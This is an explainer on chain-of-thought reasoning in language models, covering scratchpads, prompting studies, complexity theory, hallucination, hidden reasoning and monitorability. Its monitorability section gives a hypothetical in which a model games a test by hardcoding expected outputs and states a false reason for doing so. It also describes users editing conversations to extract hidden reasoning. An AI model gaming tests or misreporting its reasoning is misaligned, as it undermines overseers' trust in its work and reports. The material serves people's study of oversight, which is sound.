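# Chain-of-thought reasoning in language models: accuracy, hallucination, creativity and monitorability

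## What a chain of thought is

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a large language model writes as it works towards an answer, before it gives that answer. Large language models are the systems behind chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The chain may be three lines of arithmetic for a simple sum, but for a hard proof or software bug it may be an untidy record of attempts, checks and abandoned ideas, many times longer than the answer. The newest models from these three companies write one by default, and their users see at most a summary of it.

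### How written steps become memory

A language model produces text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. At each step, the model takes all the text so far, including the user's question, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. These steps repeat on the longer text until the program picks a token that marks the end.

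Within a single run, information passes up through a fixed stack of layers. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, in which each layer can use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. The lower layers cannot use a result computed in the higher layers, even on the next run, unless the model writes that result as a token. The next run then takes in the token at the bottom layer, like the words of the question. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and safety institutes, therefore describes the chain as a form of working memory. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, has to pass through the written text at some point. Theorists have shown that writing out intermediate steps makes a Transformer strictly more powerful.

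A small problem shows the difference. A bakery bakes 8 trays of 12 rolls, sells 54 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does it fill?

Suppose the user tells the model to reply with only a number. The first token of the reply is then already the answer, so the model has to do the multiplication, subtraction and division inside its layers before it writes anything. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, describes the limits of answering in a single pass: "no scratch work, no checking, no changing approach halfway through". A current model would probably get this one right because the numbers are small. With enough further steps, the calculation would need more layers than the model has.

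Now let the model write first:

> 8 trays of 12 rolls make 96 rolls. 96 − 54 = 42, so 42 rolls remain. 42 ÷ 6 = 7. The bakery fills 7 bags.

When the model writes "42", it no longer has to multiply anything, because 96 is already in the text. To write "7", it only has to do one division. Each run of the model does a small part of the calculation and leaves the result in the text for the next run to use.

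The memory stores mistakes too. If the model writes 86 where it should have written 96, the later steps start from 86, and 32 rolls remain. The model may then report 5 bags with 2 rolls left over, or it may write that 32 does not divide evenly by 6, go back and redo the multiplication. It could not make this correction if it answered in a single pass.

A model that answers a question *q* at once draws its answer *a* from the distribution *p*(*a* | *q*), the probability of each answer given the question. A model that writes steps first draws a chain *c* from *p*(*c* | *q*) and then draws *a* from *p*(*a* | *q*, *c*). The model can be the same in both cases, and any gain then comes from having *c* as an input when it generates the answer. But *c* is also generated text, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that its steps are correct or that the answer follows from them.

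### Prompted steps, trained reasoning and explanations afterwards

The bakery solution could reach a reader by quite different routes, and the words on the page would not show which.

A user can get a chain of thought from an ordinary model by adding an instruction such as "work through this step by step", or by including a worked example of a similar problem. This is called chain-of-thought prompting, and it requires no further training. The steps appear as the first part of the reply. Korbak and colleagues point out that these steps are under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else the model writes to users, which limits how far anyone should trust them as a record of the model's reasoning.

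A reasoning model writes its steps without being asked. Its developer has trained it to produce a long chain before it replies, mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end in a good answer. The chain goes into a separate part of the output, which Anthropic calls "thinking", Google calls "thoughts" and OpenAI calls "reasoning tokens". OpenAI says a model may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens on one problem. A model that can use tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, may add to the chain after each result. Most developers also offer a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra let users turn the effort down but have no setting that turns reasoning off, although Claude may still skip it on an easy question.

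According to Korbak and colleagues, training usually rewards the final answer and does not grade the chain directly. The chain can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, including an intention to misbehave. This possibility is a large part of why safety researchers care about the chain.

In the remaining route, the explanation comes after the answer. Suppose the model replies "7" straight away, and the user then asks how it got there. The model may well write the same sentences about trays and bags, but this time they didn't help produce the 7, because it came first. If *e* is the explanation, the model draws it from *p*(*e* | *q*, *a*), so the answer is one of the inputs to the explanation. If the model had replied "8", it might have written an equally smooth justification of 8.

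Reasoning models can also give explanations of this kind, and they may have to do so without access to their earlier reasoning. For models older than GPT-5.6, OpenAI's interface by default leaves the reasoning from earlier turns out of the next input. If a user sends a follow-up message asking such a model to explain its answer, the input includes the answer but not the chain of thought that led to it. With newer models, the earlier reasoning stays in the input by default, which makes a better explanation possible but doesn't guarantee one.

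*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of one year's papers that used chains of thought (244 out of 1,000) also treated them as a way of interpreting the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 out of 27 did so. That is a small sample, but in this field a wrong account of a machine's decision could do serious harm. A chain that helps produce an answer is a better candidate for explaining it than an account the model gives later, but it can still leave out something that mattered or include a reason that made no difference.

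### Who can read it

The raw chain is the exact text the model wrote. The model's developer can read it, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model, which is one whose trained network has been published for download. OpenRouter is a service that connects customers to many companies' models. Its documentation page *Reasoning Tokens* says that most models and providers return the reasoning, and lists OpenAI's o-series as an exception.

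OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw chain of their main commercial models, and Anthropic has no setting that returns it. Customers who build software on Claude can request a summary, which a different model writes, but the newer models return an empty field by default. OpenAI also sends a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, describes the same arrangement. All three companies charge for the full hidden chain, however short the summary. They also send an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the customer can't read but can return with the next message so that the model can continue from it.

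A summary of a chain of thought is a poor substitute for the original text, because a second model writes it and may leave things out. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), a guide for people who run the company's open-weight models, recommends showing users a summary and describes OpenAI's own summariser as one that "reviews and blocks harmful content". A summary with no harmful content is therefore weak evidence that the chain of thought had none.

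The companies give several reasons for hiding the raw text. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the reasoning model o1, listed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain. OpenAI argued that a chain can reveal, say, an attempt to manipulate the user only if the model is free to write it unaltered. The company therefore could not train the chain to follow its policies or to please users. Without that training, the chain may contain things the company does not want customers to see, so OpenAI hid it. OpenAI conceded that the decision had disadvantages.

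Korbak and colleagues see the same tension but don't recommend for or against showing chains to users. Visible chains would let users spot and report problems. They would also give developers a strong legal and reputational motive to train the chain to look safe, and that training could ruin it as evidence.

The other large worry is distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. A long chain of reasoning is valuable material for this. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a support article from 2026, explains that a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its own reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation. Anthropic's newest models now reject requests with such edits, unless the customer agrees to drop the affected reasoning. The article argues that a copied model may gain abilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks, and that a chain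 can contain private information. OpenAI also removes stored reasoning in several situations to guard against distillation. It cannot hide the reasoning of its open-weight models from the people who run them, but it advises against showing the raw chain to end users, because the chain may include harmful content or reveal a business's instructions to the model.

Hiding chains of thought to prevent copying serves a company's commercial interest regardless of the effect on safety. The argument that hiding them helps monitoring holds only if the developer reads the chains and does not apply training pressure to them. Outsiders who see only summaries can do little to check either condition.

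### True, faithful and monitorable

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a model hallucinates if a user asks for the birth year of an obscure chemist and it gives a wrong year without hedging, whereas answering "I don't know" is an abstention. Any comparison of models should count both, because a model that declined every question would never hallucinate but would be useless. A false step that a model writes in its chain of thought and then corrects is not a hallucination in this sense, because the model never presents it to the user as a claim.

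Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects the process that actually produced the answer. This is separate from truth. The bakery chain with 86 in it is false, but it is faithful if the model did go on to compute from 86. A chain can also be unfaithful when every statement in it is true, if the model would have given the same answer without those statements and something the chain left out determined the answer. Faithfulness comes in degrees, since a few sentences can hardly describe everything that happens in a large network.

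A monitor is a person or a second model that reads a model's reasoning, its actions or both in order to judge its behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), seeing how a system makes its decisions helps when people find those decisions hard to supervise directly. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) follows Guan and colleagues and defines monitorability as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's ...". The property may concern the outcome (does this code do what the user asked?), the process (which steps did the model take, and which topics did it consider?) or influence (why did it choose this?). It has to be specified because the same chain can be useful for judging one of these and not another.

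In a hypothetical case, a company asks a model to repair a function that converts dates, and an automatic test checks the function on three dates. The model writes in its chain of thought: "The specification is unclear about leap years. I'll just return the three values the test looks for." It does so, and the test passes. This is reward hacking, or earning a reward by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. A monitor that reads the chain of thought catches the hack immediately.

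Suppose the engineers then add a clear rule about leap years and run the model again, and it still returns the three fixed values. The unclear specification was apparently not why the model returned them, so the part of the chain that gave this reason was unfaithful. A monitor relying on that part would have misidentified why the model cheated, and the engineers would have rewritten the specification for nothing. But the sentence about the three values was accurate, and the monitor needed only that sentence to block the code. Korbak and colleagues make the general point that a chain need not represent the whole reasoning process to be useful as a safety measure.

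Conversely, a chain might track the model's computation closely but be written in a private shorthand that no reader can follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore measures legibility, whether a human can read and follow the reasoning, separately from faithfulness.

Researchers have studied two main questions about chains of thought. The first is how written reasoning affects answers, including whether it makes them more often correct, less often invented or more original, and what drawbacks it has. The second is what the reasoning reveals about how a model reached its answer. A chain of thought could greatly improve a model's arithmetic and still show a monitor very little about why the model answered as it did.

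## 2021–2023: Prompts that ask a model to write out its steps

In 2021, a large language model could write a short computer program but often could not work out its output. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. Over the next two years, researchers found that models did much better at such tasks when they wrote out intermediate steps. Many came to believe that writing out steps would make models more truthful as well as more able. The experiments gave good evidence of greater ability but much weaker evidence of greater truthfulness. All the scores below come from models that developers have long since replaced.

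### Scratchpads

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, blamed part of the trouble on models having to answer in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Without changing the network's design, they trained it to write its working in a "scratchpad" between the question and the answer. For 29 + 57, the model used long addition, as taught at school. It added 9 and 7, wrote 6 and carried 1, then added 2, 5 and the carried 1 to get 8, with 0 to carry. It then gave the answer, 86.

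They fine-tuned models, which means training existing models further on examples of one task, using 100,000 such sums with up to eight digits. The models ranged from 2 million to 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to add, while models that gave only the total failed even at the largest size. On sums with nine or ten digits, longer than any in training, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while the scratchpad models kept improving as they got bigger.

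The scratchpad models had seen the whole method in training, while the others had seen only totals. To test whether this difference explained the scratchpad models' better results, the researchers took models trained with a scratchpad and then trained them to answer directly. The earlier training brought no significant benefit, so the models apparently needed to write out the steps when answering.

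The technique did not always improve accuracy. Nye and colleagues also trained a model of 137 billion parameters to trace Python programs line by line, writing down the value of each variable. With 374 training tasks, the tracing model got 5% of the test programs right, against 10% for a model that predicted the output directly. The researchers then added to the training data about 17,000 programs that a model had written, with a record of each program's execution. After this, the tracing model got 17% right, compared with 5% for direct prediction. Further data raised the tracing model's accuracy to 27%.

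Scratchpad training required a supply of worked traces. Nye and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might remove this need by rewarding a model for correct answers and giving smaller rewards for longer scratchpads. Rewarding correct answers later became the basis of reasoning models.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting was already available and required no training. A user puts a few solved problems into the prompt, followed by a new one, and the model continues the pattern. The solved problems normally consisted of a question and an answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added a few sentences of working to each. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the added working is that the cans hold 6 balls and 5 + 6 = 11. The researchers wrote eight examples by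 hand and used them for four of their five collections of maths problems.

The hardest collection was GSM8K, which has school word problems that take several steps. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of them when the examples in its prompt gave only the answers and 56.9% when the same examples also showed the steps. GPT-3's score rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. The previous record, 55%, came from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task and a second model trained to check its solutions.

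Small models gained nothing from writing out their steps, and many got worse. A GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K, because models of that size wrote fluent chains that made no sense. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for gains at around 100 billion parameters, although the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM tripled its score. The gains also depended on the problem needing several steps. On single-operation problems, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without written steps, and GPT-3 fell by two points with them.

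To find out why writing out steps helped, Wei and colleagues tested three cut-down versions of the steps. They report the fullest results for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K without steps and 14.3% with them.

- If the benefit came from writing down the right equation, the equation alone should be enough. LaMDA scored 5.4% that way. Equations did help on easier problems, where the wording translates directly into a sum.
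- If the model only needed more computation before answering, meaningless text should work too. The researchers had it write a row of dots as long as the equation, and it scored 6.4%.
- If the working only served to call up relevant knowledge, its position should not matter. With the working placed after the answer, LaMDA scored 6.1%.

PaLM showed the same pattern on GSM8K. The model therefore seems to have used the content of the steps, at least on these problems and without training in any other format.

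Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains that had led LaMDA to a correct answer on GSM8K, and nearly all were sound. In one exception, the problem asked how many of 36 penguins were still sunbathing after a third went swimming and another third went into a cave. The model worked out that 12 swim and 12 enter the cave, then gave the correct answer, 12, without doing the subtraction. Flawed reasoning rarely reaches the right answer when the answer can be any number, but the researchers warned that this is much more likely on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

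"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" described the chain of thought as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", which might show where the reasoning had gone wrong. It added that nobody could yet fully describe the computation behind an answer, and it left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'".

### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the eight examples were optional. They gave the model a question and began its reply with "Let's think step by step", and the model continued from there. A program then fed all of this text back to the model with a second phrase, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model filled in the number. This is called zero-shot prompting because the prompt contains no solved problems.

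On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the sentence raised the score from 17.7% to 78.7% for the same GPT-3 version that Wei and colleagues had used. With eight worked examples, the model scored 93.0%, but somebody had to write the examples, and they had to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues used examples from a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge instead, the model scored only 27.0% on MultiArith.

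The gain depended heavily on the wording of the added sentence. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, both close to the score with no added sentence. The model had evidently learned to work through such problems during training, but a plain question did not bring out that ability. Kojima and colleagues could not say where the ability came from because OpenAI had not published the details of the training. Later models often write out steps without being asked, and asking for them now helps less.

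| Study | Model | Test | Without steps | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nye and colleagues | Google model, 137 billion parameters | Evaluating polynomials | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Nye and colleagues | Google model, 8 billion, fine-tuned | Evaluating polynomials | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Wei and colleagues | PaLM, 540 billion | Joining the last letters of four words | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Wei and colleagues | PaLM, 540 billion | StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that combine several facts) | 68.6% | 77.8% |
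| Wei and colleagues | GPT-3, 175 billion | CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 79.5% | 73.5% |
| Kojima and colleagues | GPT-3, 175 billion | GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Kojima and colleagues | GPT-3, 175 billion | CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 64.6% |

In both studies, GPT-3 did worse on CommonsenseQA when it wrote out its steps. Kojima and colleagues found that many of its chains of thought on that test were reasonable, but it sometimes gave several options as its final answer when the test allowed only one. In arithmetic, it sometimes reached the right answer, kept writing and changed it to a wrong one.

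### Voting over several chains

A model chooses each token partly at random, so it can write a different chain each time. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains for each question and took the most common final answer. A single chain can reach a wrong answer because of one unlucky step. This vote estimates which answer has the highest total probability over all the chains the model might write, Σ*c* *p*(*c* | *q*) *p*(*a* | *q*, *c*) in the notation used earlier.

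Suppose a model makes five independent attempts at a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if three, four or five attempts are:

> 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote over five independent attempts is right about 68% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, voting lowers accuracy to about 32%. With 25 attempts, the figures are about 85% and 15%. Voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be chosen, so if a model has learned a false fact and repeats it in most of its chains, voting will usually select it.

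Voting works better on arithmetic, because there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose the model that is right 40% of the time has to give a number, and no two of its wrong attempts agree. The right answer then wins whenever it appears at least twice in five attempts, which happens about 66% of the time. Real mistakes sometimes coincide, so this is the most favourable case, but it helps explain why the method did so well on maths.

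On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. It also reversed the loss on some tasks where writing out steps had lowered accuracy. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 84.8% when it answered directly, 79.1% with a single chain and 86.3% with the vote. Generating forty chains takes about forty times as much compute as generating one, although Wang and colleagues found that five or ten brought most of the gain.

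Wang and colleagues tried giving more weight to the chains that the model rated as more probable, but this was no better than choosing the most common answer. PaLM's probabilities hardly distinguished good solutions from bad ones. Agreement among the chains was more informative, because answers shared by more chains were more often correct. They suggested treating low agreement as a sign of uncertainty, so that the model could abstain.

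None of these methods checks the steps. Asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, PaLM wrote one chain that compared populations of about 88,000 and 95,000 and correctly concluded that it is not. Both figures were slightly wrong, but self-consistency still counted the chain's answer in the vote. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes that a scratchpad does not validate each step from one state to the next, and that neither scratchpads nor ordinary chains keep alternative candidates. Self-consistency supplies alternatives but has no test for a false step.

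### Look-ups between the steps

A model needs a source for facts it cannot work out by writing more steps, such as an obscure chemist's date of birth. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) let PaLM look up such facts on Wikipedia in the middle of its reasoning. The model wrote a thought about what information was missing, then an action. A program added the result to the text as an observation, and the model used it to write the next thought. Only three actions were available: fetch the opening sentences of a page, find the next sentence on the page that contained a given phrase, and finish with an answer.

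On FEVER, which asks whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim, ReAct scored 60.9% and chain-of-thought prompting scored 56.3%. Answering without any steps scored 57.1%, so chain-of-thought prompting on its own did not help. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for chain-of-thought prompting.

Yao and colleagues then read 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA attempts from each method. Invented facts or steps accounted for 56% of the failures with chain-of-thought prompting and none with ReAct. Among the correct answers, 14% of those from chain-of-thought prompting contained inventions, compared with 6% for ReAct. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain-of-thought prompting. ReAct's fixed cycle gave the model less freedom in its reasoning, and it sometimes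 got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that found nothing useful. The samples are small, but they suggest that look-ups replaced one kind of error with others and left the total about the same.

The best results came from combining the methods. On FEVER, the model scored 64.6% by sampling a set of ordinary chains and searching Wikipedia only when no answer won at least half the votes. The better order on HotpotQA was to search first and vote only if the search ran out of steps, which scored 35.1%. Systems trained specifically for these tests did far better, scoring 89.5% on FEVER and 67.5% on HotpotQA.

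ReAct also did well in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, where its best prompt completed 71% of the tasks, compared with 45% for a prompt with actions but no thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes this success to close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, and reports that changes as small as swapping in synonyms could lower performance. This weakens the claim that interleaved thoughts improve planning, but it doesn't affect the counts of invented facts on HotpotQA.

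### Questioning a draft

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tried to reduce factual errors without using outside sources. In their method, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers those questions, and then revises the draft. In their example, a chatbot lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. It then asks itself "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", answers Chicago, and leaves her out of the revised list.

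This can work because models often answered a narrow question correctly after getting the same fact wrong in a list. When Llama 65B, an open-weight model from Meta, listed people of a given profession born in a given city, about 17% of the names were right, but it correctly answered about 70% of questions about the individual people. The questions had to be open, because models tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggested. Hiding the draft while the model answered also helped, because models tended to repeat earlier mistakes they could see.

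On the list questions, the best version of the method raised the share of correct names from 17% to 36%. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call that a relatively small reduction, though the lists lost more than a third of their correct names. The method worked better on biographies. The share of statements that an automatic fact-checker could support rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average length fell from 16.6 facts to 12.3. The average biography therefore had about 9 supported facts both before and after, while the number of unsupported facts fell from about 7 to between 3 and 4.

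The model can correct an error only if it knows the right answer when asked directly. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that in specialised fields such as engineering, a model with no outside data may confirm its own wrong answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues had already proposed adding a search engine to the checking step. Their method beat Perplexity's search-based system on biographies overall, but Perplexity's system did better on very rare facts.

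They also tried the plain instruction to think step by step on the chat model Llama 2 70B. It did not reduce false statements. In biographies, the share of supported statements was 41.3% without the instruction and 41.1% with it. On the list questions, the model named slightly more correct people with the instruction, but the number of wrong people per list rose from 3.93 to 8.92. This was evidence against the hope that the instruction, which had greatly improved arithmetic, would also make a model's facts more reliable. The test covered only a prompt, so it doesn't show how much the trained reasoning models that first appeared a year later hallucinate.

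## 2023–2025: Why written steps help, and on which tasks

Early prompting experiments showed that written steps helped a great deal with arithmetic and hardly at all with recalling facts, but did not show why. Researchers have since offered two explanations. The first is that a Transformer can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it has to write a token, so writing out steps lets it do more of them. The second is that written steps let a model connect facts that rarely appear in the same training document.

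### Five cups and a long list of swaps

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 5. The ball moves to position 3, then 4, then 2, and stays at 2. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap needs only the last position and the next swap to work out the new one.

A model that has to answer immediately processes the whole list in parallel through a fixed number of layers. One layer could combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, and the next layer could combine those results in pairs. A thousand swaps would take ten layers this way, and a million would take twenty. A long enough list would therefore need more layers than the model has.

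Whether a cleverer method could track five cups in a fixed number of rounds depends on whether two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are equal. TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers of logic gates, however long the input, using a reasonable number of gates, some of which take majority votes. NC¹ lets the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input's length, but uses simpler gates. Tracking five cups is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so a TC⁰ method for it would mean the two classes are equal. Most theorists believe they differ, but nobody had proved it when the papers below appeared. Five is the smallest number of cups that makes the problem this hard, because a known shortcut works for four.

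In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues trained small Transformers on a version of this puzzle in which each instruction could rearrange all five items. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five positions. Models that wrote out the arrangement after each instruction solved the task even with very few layers.

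The models that wrote steps had also received more information in training, because they saw all the intermediate arrangements. Li and colleagues therefore trained other models to predict the same arrangements without reading those predictions back in, and these models still couldn't do the task. For comparison, they tested a running total that wraps around to zero at 7. Order doesn't matter in a sum, and shallow models trained with the intermediate totals could do this task for moderately long lists without writing anything.

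*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for school mathematics. It covers arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations, in a simplified number system with finitely many values. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems without written steps only if its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. If it writes out the steps, five layers of constant width are enough for arithmetic and four for equations. According to the paper, writing steps gives the network an "effective depth" that grows with the length of the chain.

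Li and colleagues use the same idea to explain why writing a row of dots did not help LaMDA. In their account, a step is useful only if it feeds an intermediate result back into the input, and dots don't contain one.

### Which problems open up as the chain gets longer

How much a chain adds to what a transformer can compute depends on the chain's length relative to the input length, *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal worked this out for several chain lengths in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The last column of the table gives the conjecture needed to show that each limit or gain is real.

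| Written steps | What a Transformer can solve | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰, which would exclude tracking five cups | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| About log *n* | At most problems that need very little memory (the class L), which would exclude finding whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets | L ≠ NL |
| About *n* | Everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including tracking five cups | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
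| About *n*² | The one-way-street problem | TC⁰ ≠ NL |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | TC⁰ ≠ P |

Very short chains seem to be of little use. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a problem that a logarithmic number of steps would make solvable. They also note that a polynomial number of runs through a large model would probably take too much computation to be practical. The result for *P* describes only what a model could compute with ideal parameters, which a trained model may not achieve.

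The results showing what Transformers can compute with written steps don't rely on unproven conjectures, because the proofs construct Transformers that perform the computations. Li and colleagues, for example, use one written token for each gate of a circuit. But the proofs idealise the Transformer's design. Merrill and Sabharwal assume a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer looks back at earlier tokens, and a slightly unusual normalisation step.

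The claim that a model without steps *cannot* do the same usually depends on a conjecture, but it can be proved for models with fixed numerical precision. Most of this work lets the numbers inside the network become more precise as the input gets longer, whereas real chips use a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32. Li and colleagues proved that, with fixed precision, a Transformer without steps is confined to AC⁰, a weaker class that has no majority gates. Theorists have long known that AC⁰ circuits cannot tell whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Such a Transformer therefore cannot track the cups either, because if the same two cups are swapped for every 1 and left alone for every 0, their final order shows whether the number of 1s is odd.

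*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) still cites both sets of results to explain what chains add. But these results concern inputs that grow without limit. A model with a hundred layers can do far more than ten rounds of combining swaps, so the theorems don't establish the length at which a particular model will fail. They also don't guarantee that training will find the right parameters. Feng and colleagues tested whether it does on four tasks, including finding the smallest number of edits that turns one string into another. Models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. With enough worked examples, models that wrote steps learned the complete solutions, and they also did well on inputs longer than any in training.

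### Facts that rarely appear together

Limited computation can't be the whole explanation, because written steps sometimes help with questions that need almost none. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but a page about a country rarely describes its capital's climate. A model trained on such pages has had little training in connecting France directly to an oceanic climate, but plenty in connecting France to Paris and Paris to its climate. Writing "the capital of France is Paris" lets the model use both connections.

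In symbols, let *A* be the known fact, *C* the thing to predict and *B* an intermediate fact that carries all of *A*'s influence on *C*. Then

> *P*(*C* | *A*) = Σ*B* *P*(*C* | *B*) *P*(*B* | *A*)

The model may have a poor estimate of the left-hand side but good estimates of both terms on the right. Prystawski and colleagues proved that this happens in a simple case, where the variables form a chain and the training data shows only neighbouring pairs. In their set-up, the best direct estimate the model can learn for pairs that never appear together is a uniform guess. Estimating through the variables in between preserves part of the true relationship, so the result is less biased.

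They then tested the idea on messier data. They built ten networks of 100 binary variables, with known probabilities linking them, and trained a small language model on a million samples from each. Each sample included only a cluster of closely related variables. The researchers kept certain strongly related pairs from ever appearing in the same sample, then tested the model on those pairs.

The model did better when it first wrote values for intermediate variables, and it did about as well choosing the variables itself as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help. Steps also helped little when each training sample showed nearly all the variables, or when the samples grouped variables that had little to do with one another. In the latter case, the model had learned no reliable links to join. It was nearly perfect without any steps on strongly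 related pairs that had appeared together in training.

Where direct prediction failed, the model tended to rely on how common each value was overall. For the France question, this would mean naming the most common climate among cities. This could plausibly cause some false answers, and writing a step could prevent them, but only if the model knows the facts that the step connects. Prystawski and colleagues caution that their artificial worlds are much simpler than language, and that the findings apply best to prompts without worked examples.

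### Which tasks gain from a prompt

If steps mainly add serial computation, prompting for them should help most on tasks that require computation. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) checked this by searching 4,642 conference papers. They found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, in 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. Across these three kinds of task, the average score rose from 45.5 to 56.9. On all other tasks, it rose from 56.1 to 56.8, which Sprague and colleagues don't count as a success because a model that writes steps also uses more computation.

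Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Written steps raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K but barely changed them on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with subjects from law to physics, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. This is a rough way to sort questions, since an equals sign in the output partly reflects the model's approach, but the result is hard to read as evidence of a general benefit from deliberation.

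Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people and Kelly says that Courtney overstated the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. They had models write the plan as a short program, then compared three ways of getting the answer: the model stated it at once, the model worked through the program in steps, or a computer ran the program. On many of the tests, having a plan accounted for little of the gain from chain of thought. Working through the plan in steps accounted for much more, and running the program was usually more accurate than either method that relied on the model. On this evidence, a chain of thought works like a calculator that is slow and makes errors, but it can also be used on problems that a calculator can't handle.

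The evidence for the locality explanation is more mixed. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions combine several facts, 10 of the 14 models improved significantly. But chain-of-thought prompting brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, whose questions also require several facts, one after another.

### Tasks where steps lower the score

People sometimes do worse at a task when they have to put their thinking into words. For example, describing a face aloud can make it harder to recognise later. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models show six such effects from psychology.

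Accuracy fell most on a task that used made-up grammars. The model received 15 letter strings that followed hidden rules, then judged whether a new string followed them too. Each string that broke the rules differed from a valid one by a single letter. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Direct answer | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
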